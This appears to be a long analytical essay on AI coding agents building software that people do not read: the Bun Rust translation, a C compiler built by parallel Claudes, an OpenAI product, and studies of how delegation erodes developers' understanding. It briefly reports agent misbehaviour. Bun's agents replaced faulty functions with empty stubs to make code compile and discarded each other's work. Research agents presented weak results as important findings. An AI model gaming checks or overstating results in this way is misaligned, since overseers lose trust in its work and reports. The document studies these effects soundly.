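Two weeks after the purchase, Delinea and the security-key maker Yubico (2026) announced a product that requires a person to use a physical key to approve an agent's most consequential actions, such as releasing software. They advertise it for "AI Software Factory" workflows. StrongDM's new owner evidently expects customers to want a person to approve releases, though the product isn't evidence of how StrongDM's own team works.

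Osmani reports that Dex Horthy, co-founder of the start-up HumanLayer, ran another dark factory for about four months, which led to a major failure that took painstaking manual debugging to pinpoint. Osmani expects problems in such factories to surface late, because the tests can keep passing while people's knowledge of the system shrinks. This is a single case, retold briefly, so it does not refute StrongDM's method, particularly as Osmani does not say whether Horthy used hidden scenarios.

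### Translating Bun

The Bun project had much better means of checking its code. Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and was tired of the resulting crashes and memory leaks. Rust, another language, rejects many such mistakes before a program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days under his supervision. He estimates that the work would have taken three engineers a year. Anthropic owns Bun and made the model he used, Claude Fable 5, so his account also advertises Anthropic's product.

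Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. He tried the process on three files before running the agents on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each change, one copy wrote it, two others reviewed it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that it was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled and looked plausible but freed memory that another part of the program was still using.

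Early on, the agents undid each other's work by running commands that discarded unsaved changes. When Sumner asked them to make the code compile, they replaced some of the faulty functions with empty ones. Each time, he changed the instructions for the whole process instead of correcting the code by hand.

Bun's existing test suite was the most important check. It was written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version without alteration. On Linux it contained 60,624 tests, which made almost 1.4 million comparisons. Two days after the first full run, failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running and merged the new code only when all of them passed on all six platforms.

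Even so, 19 known faults got through. In one, the agents copied a check that also added a file to a list. Zig always runs such a check, but the Rust compiler removes its equivalent from the released program, so the file was never added and live reloading sometimes broke. In another, a temporary number that an agent left in the code cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the lower limit. The team has fixed all 19, and Sumner reports that the new version also removes 128 bugs from the old one.

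Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used the Rust version of Bun since June. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code and concluded that this version was running on millions of devices. According to Sumner, Claude Code started slightly faster, but otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change.

Sumner did read a lot of the code, comparing the Zig and Rust versions side by side. He also read the guide and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences. The change added about a million lines, more than anyone could have read in 11 days. But the agents had kept the old structure, and Sumner says that anyone who understood the Zig code can understand the Rust. Bun's programmers therefore kept most of their "theory" of the program, in Naur's sense. The project is impressive evidence of what agents can produce, but we can learn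 little from it about software that nobody has ever understood.

### A compiler with another compiler to copy

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reports on an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents wrote a C compiler in two weeks, with no old code to translate. They produced 100,000 lines of Rust without internet access. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions of Claude Opus 4.6 and cost just under $20,000. Carlini gave the agents the goal and a few features of the design, then put most of his effort into the tests and tools they would use to check their progress.

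At first the agents worked through existing compiler test suites, each on a different failing test. This stopped working when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because that is one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. His test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the new compiler's files. If it failed, the program recompiled some of those files with GCC and tested again to narrow down the fault. Different agents could then repair different files at the same time. They later had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

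The finished compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor and passes 99 percent of most compiler test suites, but it can't replace GCC. It relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its own tools for the last steps of building a program were still buggy. Even with all its optimisations on, it produces less efficient programs than GCC does with all optimisations off. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations but largely failed, because new features and bug fixes kept breaking things that had worked.

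Tests and GCC provided almost all the checking during the project. Afterwards, Carlini judged the code reasonable but well below expert standard, and Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that the compiler specialist Chris Lattner reviewed it and was generally impressed. A specialist could evidently follow the code even though no person had written it. Carlini, who used to break into companies' products to test their security, is still uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never personally verified. He warns that people see the tests pass and assume the job is done, when it rarely is.

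### A new product at OpenAI

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how an OpenAI team spent five months building an internal product with Codex, the company's coding agent, and wrote none of the code by hand. The team had no earlier program to copy and no established test suite. The product grew to about a million lines through roughly 1,500 pull requests, or proposed changes to the code. Three engineers directed the work at first and seven by the end. Hundreds of OpenAI employees have used the product, and Lopopolo estimates that building it took a tenth of the time manual coding would have taken.

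The team had no reference to test against, so it had to build its own checks. It let Codex start the application, click through it, take screenshots, read its logs and measure its speed. An agent could reproduce a bug, record a video of it, fix it and record a second video showing the fix. Automatic rules also limited which parts of the code could depend on which others. Other agents reviewed each change until they approved it. People chose the priorities, turned users' comments into acceptance criteria and judged the results.

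The engineers could read the code but did not have to. *Zero Human-Written Code*, a summary by the software company ZenML, describes a stricter rule of no human review, but Lopopolo mentions review comments from people and small clean-up changes that someone can check in under a minute. He writes that humans "always remain in the loop", though agents often merge their own changes without waiting for approval. By the usual definition, the engineers are on the loop, rather than in it, for most of the code.

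The agents copied whatever patterns they found in the code, including bad ones. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up until this became too much work. They then wrote down rules for good code and had agents check regularly for violations. Lopopolo says the team does not yet know whether the design will stay coherent over several years. This is a serious gap, because Osmani expects a project full of unread code to run into difficulty at about five months.

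The team also accepts more risk than many others could. It requires few checks before changes go through, because it considers mistakes easy to correct and delays more harmful. This is reasonable for a tool used mostly by colleagues, but the same mistake would do much more harm at a bank or a hospital.

### Written by AI, read by whom?

Agents wrote nearly all the new code in these four projects, but people read very different amounts of it. StrongDM's team reads none on principle, while Sumner compared long stretches of Bun with the original. The share of code that AI wrote therefore doesn't indicate how much people have read.

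Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Merging a change means accepting it into the main version of a program. This can follow a careful review by a person, a quick look or an automatic test, and the percentage doesn't show which. It also measures the amount of code rather than its difficulty, so a thousand lines of routine tests can outweigh a ten-line change that took a week of thought.

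Anthropic's newer index is meant to measure responsibility for the work. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means that Claude carries the work forward while people supervise. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people can supervise a project without reading the code it produces. The index suggests that people at Anthropic are delegating larger pieces of work, but it doesn't measure how well they understand the results.

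### When passing the tests is not the job

Research is a harder test than most programming because nobody knows the answer in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each question, they gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 in model credits and further credits for computing to write a paper good enough for such a conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

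The agents wrote the code, ran the experiments and produced complete papers without help. The authors gave the papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions much like those of the original researchers, but they tested them on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up, and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Neither spent even half of its model credits, although both papers fell short of the agents' own standard.

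The AI reviewers of the agents' papers found many of the faults that the human authors later identified, and in dozens of rounds they never recommended accepting either paper. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and carrying on. At Bun, a reviewer's complaint usually pointed to a particular repair, such as keeping a piece of memory for longer. When the papers' reviewers objected that an experiment could not answer the question, the agents needed a different experiment, and they rarely had a good one.

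Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors knew they were grading work written by an AI system. They may also have preferred their own approach. To test whether their software had held the agents back, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its native tools. They found nearly all the same failures. They plan further trials with newer models, which may do better.

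Their result does not contradict Anthropic's index, because these agents worked alone for almost a week, while Claude's colleagues there can reject a bad direction on the first day. But it is a good reason not to infer from a working codebase that the project was worth doing.

### What suits the method, and what does not

Agents can build software with little human reading of the code when something outside their control already determines the correct behavior. Good examples are translating code between programming languages, writing compilers, and writing programs that must follow a published format. StrongDM's imitation of Okta is probably better suited to this approach than the access-control software it helps to test, because the imitation has a real service to match.

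The check also has to be fast and hard to fake. Osmani would let agents' code go unread only where a test uses few resources, runs often and gives a clear answer. He quotes Horthy's rule of thumb that an agent stays reliable for three to ten steps and starts to lose track of the task after twenty. The long projects at Anthropic consisted of many small jobs, so they don't refute this rule. Bun's agents usually dealt with a single file, a group of compiler errors or a failing test, and each session on the C compiler started fresh.

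New products are less suitable, though an internal tool with patient users and easily corrected mistakes can be a reasonable place to try the method. It is a poor fit for software in which a rare mistake does great harm and tests are unlikely to catch it. Osmani would keep people reading the code for logins, billing and interfaces that other companies depend on. StrongDM's product belongs in this group, so the team that went furthest in abandoning human review did so where the case for review is particularly strong. Its hidden scenarios may make up for the lack of review, but outsiders can't judge this without published results.

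Large old business systems are also difficult because many have incomplete tests, and some of what they must do is known only to the people who run them. A company could ask agents to write the missing tests first, but if the agents derive them from the existing code, the tests will record its bugs as correct behaviour. Bun's rapid translation depended on the project's existing test suite, and a company without one would need people who know what its system is supposed to do.

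## Do people stop understanding what they delegate?

When nobody reads an agent's code, the project depends on people who know what the program should do and why. Storey saw a team without such people in an entrepreneurship course she taught. The students had been adding features quickly, but by week eight even simple changes were breaking the program in unexpected places. They blamed messy code. When she went through the problems with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together, and they had not written their reasons down.

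Her triple-debt model separates three problems such a team can have. Technical debt consists of shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder. Cognitive debt is the erosion of the team's shared understanding. Intent debt builds up when the goals, limits and reasons behind a system are missing from its documents or out of date. A team can have tidy code and still have a lot of cognitive and intent debt.

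Each debt tends to increase the others. Newcomers who can't find out why a system works as it does will misunderstand it and make poor changes, which leave the code harder to understand. Storey expects AI to reduce technical debt, because agents can tidy code and write tests, but she expects the other two to grow. Those two are also harder to notice, because software that scans for messy code can't detect what a team has forgotten. The signs she lists are indirect: a change has effects its author did not expect, developers avoid parts of the system, or newcomers take a long time to become useful despite good documentation. She also thinks people should record their reasons when they make a decision, because those reasons may be impossible to recover later.

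The student team is only one case, and students in a hurry were forgetting the reasons for their decisions long before AI could write code. Storey says that cognitive debt is not new, but she argues that AI makes it grow faster, because people have to form some idea of how code works to write it, even badly, but can accept generated code without doing so. Several research groups tested this idea in 2026.

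### Looking for planted errors

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, compared how well 35 people understood code they had written themselves and code they had produced with a chat model. The participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one small Java method alone and another with the model's help, and only read the description of a third. The three tasks were to remove the last line break from a text, turn percentages into grades, and calculate an invoice. The researchers varied which task went with which condition. In this crossover design, each person served as their own comparison.

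All the methods had to pass the researchers' tests. The researchers then planted errors in them, for example by changing a plus to a minus or shifting a number by one, and asked the participants to find the errors by reading. Nobody had told the participants to expect this. On average, they found 88.5 percent of the errors in their own code and took 2 minutes and 3 seconds per method. In the code they had produced with the model, they found 80 percent and took 2 minutes and 33 seconds per method.

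The main statistical test combined speed and success in one measure:

seconds per error = time spent searching ÷ planted errors found

After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Oertel and colleagues estimated 32.5 seconds for self-written code and 41.6 for code made with the model. The p-value is 0.043, just below the usual limit of 0.05. If there were no real effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 4 times in 100. The 95 percent confidence interval for the advantage is wide, from about 1 to 38 percent.

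The difference from unfamiliar code was much clearer. Participants who had only read the task description needed 87.2 seconds to find each error, so those who had worked with the model had learned a good deal about the resulting code. Working with the model also saved them about ten minutes of programming and added only half a minute to the search for errors. For small methods like these, the model seems worth using if a team can accept roughly one more missed error for every three methods.

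Part of the advantage came from memory. Participants said they recognised 59 percent of the errors they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34 percent of those in code made with the model. Memory fades, and the experiment can't show whether the gap would last a month.

### When the agent edits the files

Using an agent is closer to full delegation than using a chat model, because the agent changes the files itself, while a chat model's user has to fit its answers into the program. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 54 computer-science students either an agent or a restricted chatbot. The chatbot couldn't see the student's files and gave at most five lines of generic code at a time, so its users had to write most of the code themselves. Both groups had 50 minutes to build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe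 on a five-by-five board.

Students who used the agent finished faster and built more accurate websites than those who used the chatbot. All the students then answered 12 questions about their code, seeing only short snippets of it. Some questions tested whether they remembered what was in the code, and others covered the purpose of a snippet or what would happen if someone changed it. The agent group scored much lower (p < 0.002). The two groups' averages differed by more than 0.80 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.80 means that about 79 percent of the chatbot users did better than the average agent user.

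This is stronger evidence than the planted-errors result. The gap remained when Balepur and colleagues accounted for the accuracy of the websites, which matters because students with unfinished websites may have received easier questions. But the agent's users were not clearly worse on questions that asked them to predict the effect of a change, which is arguably the ability a maintainer needs most.

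A second task tested that ability more directly. The students had 20 minutes to add a new way of winning, coloured symbols and a reset button to their own website, this time all with only the chatbot. The students who had used the agent did slightly better, but they had started from better code. After the researchers adjusted for this, the students who had written their own code did better. The agent had given its users good code that they did not know how to build on, and in this small task the two effects roughly cancelled out.

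Among students who used the agent, beginners handed in websites as accurate as those of more skilled students but understood them less well. A manager or teacher who looked only at the finished websites could not have told the two groups apart. The students noticed that they understood less but still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy.

### Learning a new tool

Developers also need general knowledge to judge an agent's work, and they usually pick it up while programming. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI interferes with this learning. They recruited 52 developers, most with at least four years of experience, who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half could ask a chat assistant based on GPT-4o for help, including complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took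 a quiz without AI.

Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent. The paper gives a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The effect size was 0.738 and the p-value 0.010, so the result is fairly solid for a study of this size. The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining bugs. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391).

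In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questions whether the paper proves that AI makes people slower and dumber, as some readers assumed. His doubt is reasonable, because the AI users were not slower and the quiz tested one new library right after a short exercise. It did not test general ability, or even whether the developers understood the programs they had just produced. But people who don't know a library will struggle to notice when an agent misuses it.

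Two smaller experiments, both summarised by Oertel and colleagues, found less of a loss. In a study by Qiao and colleagues, 15 people working on an existing codebase performed better with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, but did not understand the code any better. Alakmeh and colleagues studied 21 people and found no major difference in comprehension between work with and without AI. However, participants who let the AI steer did well only while they had it, and struggled to explain the code or apply what they had learned elsewhere.

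These results are a reason for caution about the average effect of AI, but studies this small can easily miss a moderate loss. They may also have averaged together people who lost a lot of understanding and people who lost none. The larger experiments also found big differences between users.

### Who keeps the understanding

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups by how they had used the assistant.

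| What the developers did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions at first, then let AI write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Asked AI again and again to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
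| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The seven developers who asked only about concepts did about as well as the average developer without AI and were among the faster users. The four who kept asking AI to fix or check their code were the slowest and least knowledgeable. The groups are tiny, so the exact percentages mean little. But the difference between the top and bottom halves of the table is large.

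In the website experiment, about 79 percent of the prompts to the agent simply copied the requirements. Students who wrote such prompts averaged 65 percent on the questions about their code. Those who first worked out what a requirement meant in programming terms averaged 74 percent, although their background knowledge was similar. Students who approved the agent's changes file by file scored 78 percent, while those who just sent the next prompt scored 62 percent. The careful reviewers also knew more to begin with, so their reviewing may not explain the whole difference. Even they scored below the average for the chatbot users, who wrote most of their code themselves.

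Oertel and colleagues similarly found that participants who had used the chat model were slower to find errors if much of their final code came straight from the model or if they had copied the task description into their prompts. The effect was strongest when both were true. In Qiao's experiment, participants who often checked the assistant's work understood the codebase better.

Asking for explanations did not always help. The six students who asked the agent to explain the website code averaged 64 percent, slightly below those who copied the requirements. Perhaps they asked because they were already confused. Readers may also forget an explanation if they don't use it.

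The people who kept their understanding generally still did some of the engineering. They worked out what the code should do, compared the result with their expectations, or found the cause of a failure themselves. Errors seem to have been particularly useful. In the Trio experiment, the developers without AI ran into more errors, and they outscored the AI group most on the subject of bugs. Five participants in the planted-errors experiment said they knew where to look because of their own earlier mistakes. People lose this chance to learn when an agent makes few mistakes and fixes them before anyone notices, so better agents could leave people with less understanding even as the code improves.

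No experimenter assigned people to these habits, so we can't be sure that the habits caused the better scores. Curious or confident developers may be more likely both to ask good questions and to do well on a quiz. Expecting to be tested may also matter. Oertel and colleagues describe earlier psychological experiments in which people who handed part of a task to a tool did worse on a surprise memory test, but the harm almost disappeared when they knew the test was coming. The students with the website didn't know they would have to answer questions about their code, so they had less reason to study it than developers who expect to repair their programs.

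### Debts that come due later

Experiments that last an hour or two can't show what happens when someone needs the missing understanding weeks later. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) analysed 621 diary entries by 207 undergraduates at Karlstad University in Sweden. Over eight weeks, teams of four to six built an app with features such as mood tracking and step counting. They could use AI however they liked, and the diaries did not count towards their grades.

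Some students added generated code that they did not understand, which caused no trouble until they had to change it later in the project. One wrote that by then even the simplest syntax was hard to follow. Others got code from a tool that had no access to their project, and lacked the knowledge to adapt it. Some relied on AI for so long that they stopped reading documentation and tracing errors themselves. Students who knew too little also failed to notice when the AI was wrong. Ahmad concludes that telling students to verify AI's answers is not enough, because they first need the knowledge to do so.

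A few students avoided the problem by rewriting generated code until they understood it. The diaries show how gaps in understanding can build up and cause problems later, but not how often this happens, because Ahmad gives no counts and had no group working without AI. The students were also still learning to program, so they may have struggled with code that a professional would understand quickly.

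Professionals report similar problems. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, reviewed 76 sources published between February 2025 and September 2026, mostly articles by software practitioners. Some could not explain code they had accepted, or avoided parts of a system they no longer trusted. One claimed that a ten-minute repair could turn into a four-hour investigation when nobody understood the system. Another pointed out that a departing senior engineer at least leaves behind notes, messages and colleagues, while the knowledge in an AI coding session vanishes when the session ends, which creates what Storey calls intent debt.

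The review is a good guide to what practitioners worry about, but it can't show how common the problem is, because people with strong opinions about AI are more likely to write about it. Tavantzis and colleagues also note that many of the accounts respond to a blog post that Storey, one of the review's authors, published in February 2026. They left out sources that merely repeated her position, but the remaining writers may still have picked up her terms for describing their troubles.

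Losing some understanding of a system may lead developers to lose more. Storey distinguishes offloading, which is deliberately giving a tool a limited job, from "cognitive surrender", which is accepting its answer with hardly any scrutiny. Tavantzis and colleagues suggest that surrender may be a result of cognitive debt as well as a cause. Developers who no longer understand their system can't judge the agent's next change, so they have little choice but to accept it, and then they understand even less. Nobody has yet followed a team for long enough to see whether this happens.

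### Handing the diagnosis back to the agent

The people who build coding agents are well placed to know what the tools can do, and most also use them. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 of them at 12 organisations between February and May 2026, then surveyed 80 others. Sixteen interviewees said that agents had sped up their programming, and none reported a slowdown. One had written no code by hand for six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines.

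Reviewers could not keep up with the volume of code. One interviewee said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. The code could also be hard to follow. In one case, an agent had left an old version of a function in place and repeated about a thousand lines elsewhere, so a reader had to understand both versions to tell which one mattered. Some developers knowingly accepted code they did not understand. One compared it to a landmine that might eventually explode, but felt there was no choice except to keep going.

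When such code fails, some teams give the problem back to the agent. One interviewee said that people can't understand the code, so they ask AI to find and fix the cause of the bug, then run regression tests to check that features that worked before still work. Lyu and colleagues found that 53.9 percent of the survey respondents, who build agents themselves, considered this effective, the lowest rating of the 12 practices in the survey. The method can keep a product running as long as the agent finds the fault and the tests catch any bad repair. But it doesn't restore anyone's understanding of the code, and it leaves the team more dependent on the agent at the next failure.

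Another interviewee had a bolder idea, which Lyu and colleagues call regenerative software. A team would keep its specifications, tests and tools and treat the code as disposable. If the code became outdated or incomprehensible, an agent would write it again. About 67 percent of respondents rated this as effective, though the paper presents it as the interviewee's vision, not an established practice. The same person compared today's distrust of AI to the early distrust of compilers, when programmers still wanted to check the machine code, a habit most of them eventually dropped.

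The comparison with compilers is the best argument for not worrying about lost understanding of code. Programmers gave up one kind of knowledge and could then build much larger systems. But a programmer who uses a compiler still has the source code, which states exactly what the program should do, and can keep a full understanding of the design at that level. A short request to an agent leaves many decisions to the agent, and the people who wrote the request may never learn what those decisions were. Regenerating the program could change them, including ones that users rely on.

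The comparison with compilers would therefore work best for a team that kept thorough specifications and understood them. Agents make such specifications more valuable, but several interviewees said that much of the knowledge a project needs was never written down. One developer asked colleagues why they had written something a certain way, which the agent could not do. A team with a lot of intent debt can't safely throw its code away, because the code may be the only record of what the team decided.

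### What nobody has measured yet

None of these experiments tested a large system. The participants wrote single methods, two short exercises or a small website. Some people in the planted-errors experiment saw little difference in their understanding at this size but expected the difference to grow with the program. That seems likely, because a large program would take much longer to reread than these did. But the loss might matter less in a large team if colleagues can still explain what one person doesn't understand.

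Professional teams are also largely untested. Most of the developers who learned Trio were freelance or professional programmers, but they worked alone on a task that was not their own. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies mostly cover students and novices and miss what people do over long periods at work. Usage data from AI products cover many skilled workers but can't show what they learn. The experiments also measured individuals, while cognitive debt, as Storey uses the term, belongs to a team.

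The effect of months of full delegation is also unknown. Participants in these studies sent prompts every few minutes, looked at the results and knew roughly what was happening. They also used older models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, that needed more help than current agents. Someone who writes a specification and returns twelve hours later is much less involved. The closest comparison may be the condition in which people had only read a task description, where they took more than two and a half times as long to find an error as in their own code. Someone who wrote the specification would probably do better, at least at first.

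None of the studies included hardware engineers. Because errors are expensive to fix after tape-out, chip teams may check an agent's work more closely than web developers do, and so keep more of their understanding. But they may also find it harder to learn from the agent, if other agents are as slow to answer questions as Verkor's. A useful experiment would have some teams delegate a real product to an agent for several months while others kept designing parts of theirs themselves, and then ask both groups to explain, change and repair their product without the agent.

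## Can a design work and still be beyond human understanding?

The people in those experiments worked with ordinary code, and with more time most of them could probably have understood it. People could probably also understand many of the designs that nobody has read. But experts have studied at least one design closely without fully understanding it. It is thirty years old, uses only 32 small logic cells, and came from a simple search program rather than a language model.

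### A circuit that tells two tones apart

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex wanted a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one. The output had to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. He used a corner of an FPGA with 100 cells, each of which can perform a simple logic function and pass signals to its four neighbours. Thompson provided no outside components and no clock to time the input, which would have made the task trivial. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the waves repeat every 0.1 or 1 millisecond, so many people thought the task was impossible.

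A string of 1,800 bits set the functions and connections of all the cells. As Thompson explains in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, a genetic algorithm started with 50 random strings and loaded each one into the real chip. It played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and scored the circuit by its output voltage:

fitness = 1/10 × | k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |

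Each reading is the output voltage added up over one burst. Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂, which are almost equal, so that a circuit that only copied its input would score zero. In each generation, the algorithm kept the best string and made 49 new ones from the better strings, usually by combining two of them and always with a chance of random changes to the bits. It ran for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. Earlier attempts had failed because the score counted only whether the output was above or below a threshold, so small improvements did not raise it.

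The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts. By about generation 4,100, the output switched cleanly between the two levels.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit used. He ruled out about half of them by tracing the wires that could affect the output. Next, he fixed the outputs of individual cells at 0 or 1 and left them fixed if the circuit worked just as well. The 32 cells that remained included some with no wired path to the output. Fixing one of these badly disrupted the circuit, although none of its neighbours received the result of its logic function. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

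A logic gate is a group of transistors whose voltage can vary continuously. Digital designers follow rules that let them ignore this and treat every signal as a 0 or a 1. In Thompson's account, people manage complicated systems by dividing them into parts, restricting how the parts affect each other, and repeating this at higher levels. His algorithm had no such rules and evaluated designs only by their output.

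Later tests explained much of the circuit, but not how it measures the length of a pulse. Each time the input goes high, all detectable activity stops within tens of nanoseconds. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling, the output correctly reflects how long the pulse lasted. Some physical change in the silicon must track the time while the gates are inactive. A slow build-up of charge is one guess, but neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the effect. The unconnected cells seem to adjust delays in the signals that pass through or beside them.

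The tests also showed that every high input returns the gates to the same state, so the circuit is unlikely to start behaving strangely after running for a long time. An engineer could therefore answer an important question about its reliability without knowing how it measures time. But Naur's second test requires a full justification of the circuit's structure, which nobody could give.

The circuit also depended on the conditions in which the algorithm had produced it. It worked perfectly across the temperature range of about 10°C to which the chip had been exposed during the search, but made errors outside it. When Thompson moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. The algorithm restored its performance in 100 generations, so Thompson could adapt the circuit without understanding it.

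### Radio parts that look like QR codes

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton uses a related method, inverse design, for chips that send and receive radio signals. These chips contain passive parts, which are pieces of metal shaped to filter signals, split them, or match one circuit to the next. Engineers usually start with a familiar shape and adjust its dimensions. In inverse design, they state the behaviour they want and a program finds the shape. They usually describe that behaviour with scattering parameters, which measure how much of a wave entering at one connection comes out at each connection.

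The program divides an area into tiles and fills each with metal or leaves it empty. A grid of 18 by 18 tiles allows 2³²⁴ patterns, or roughly 10⁹⁷. A genetic algorithm alters the patterns and keeps those that come closer to the target. Simulating the electromagnetic field of every pattern would be slow, so the group trained neural networks to predict how each will behave. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* describes how the group designs these patterns together with the circuits around them.

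Sengupta told the trade magazine Electronics For You that the aim is for AI to find "solutions that humans might never imagine". According to the abstract of a talk at the 2026 IEEE International Microwave Symposium, there is no reason to believe the traditional templates are optimal. That seems right, since engineers chose those templates partly because they could analyse them.

The group had several of its designs manufactured, and they worked. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* summarises an article in which Sengupta says the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. This is the designer's own comparison, but the US government and industry have backed the approach. Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) announced a joint $10 million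 project led by him.

Zhou and Sengupta (2026) acknowledge in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* that people find these structures hard to interpret and therefore hard to debug. If a chip's performance shifts after manufacture, engineers have no established method for finding out why.

But Zhou and Sengupta also say that how the structures work "has received little study", which is weaker than saying that nobody could understand them. They mention that measurements of the field near one such filter showed currents like those in coupled lines and stubs, two standard parts of radio design. Simulators can also predict how these shapes behave, which they could not do for Thompson's circuit. The Princeton designs look strange, but they are probably poorly understood more because few people have studied them than because they are beyond understanding.

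### What makes a design readable

Engineering agents that write Verilog or Rust produce much more familiar designs. Any processor engineer could follow the five-stage pipeline that Verkor's agent built. Reading Verilog takes some effort, because related steps may be hundreds of lines apart and the order of the lines doesn't show the order of events. But the design has named signals and separate modules, and it obeys the digital rules that Thompson left out.

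The search method explains part of the difference. A genetic algorithm that starts from random patterns has no human designs to draw on. A language model has learned from code that people wrote for each other, so it tends to reproduce their habits even when nobody asks it to. Frostbite's agents, for example, came up with work stealing, a scheduling technique that engineers recognised at once.

The format a design must take may matter even more. Thompson was not surprised that his circuit had no separate modules, because nothing in the string of bits that encoded it favoured them. If his algorithm could have chosen only the size of each memory in a standard processor, engineers could have understood the result, however unusual the sizes.

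*Alpha-RF* (2026) offers some support for this. It describes an agent that learned to design radio filters by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. For six specifications, its designs matched or beat those of experienced engineers, and each took seconds. For certain specifications, it concentrated on the parameters that mattered most, and the paper presents this as a sign that it had learned human design intuitions. The agent probably had much less freedom to choose shapes than a program that fills a grid of tiles.

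People can also ask for readability directly, as the OpenAI team did with its rules for good code. Sengupta's group seems to be moving in this direction too. *K-TRAIL* (2026), a paper on a related design method, cites the group's 2026 conference paper on radio amplifiers, whose title includes the phrase "controllable architectural style from classical to non-intuitive". If the method works as that title suggests, engineers could choose how much familiarity to give up for better performance.

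Some of the appeal of these methods, though, comes from giving up human understanding. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) promotes a University of Southern California method as able to reach designs that traditional engineering could not. Software agents could also move away from designs people understand if developers reward them only for passing tests and making programs faster, since those rewards do little to encourage meaningful names or separate modules. The code agents write today is readable largely because of the data they were trained on, and more training with such rewards could make it less readable.

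### Is an agent just another compiler?

The comparison between agents and compilers extends to other things that engineers use without inspecting. Chip designers don't check by eye where the layout software has put hundreds of thousands of cells, and they buy finished circuit blocks whose inner workings the supplier keeps secret. If people had to understand every level of a machine before using it, nobody could use a computer. An agent might be the next layer. Engineers would work on specifications as they now work on C or Verilog, and would rarely look at the agent's code, just as they rarely look at machine code now.

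This argument is right that not knowing a lower layer can be harmless. It is harmless when people can learn everything they need to know about that layer from its interface. Thompson's cells had no such interface, because they affected each other through more than their wires. Engineers have several reasons to trust a compiler's interface, but some of those reasons apply to agents better than others.

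One is that the input has a stable meaning. Published standards define what a line of C or Verilog does. The standards have gaps, but two experts will usually agree on what a program should do, while they might well disagree about a page of English. Verkor's missing line about clock cycles shows how much such a page can leave unspecified. Frostbite's formal specification language is closer to a programming language in this respect. But agents wrote the specification, so people would have to learn to read it before they were in a C programmer's position.

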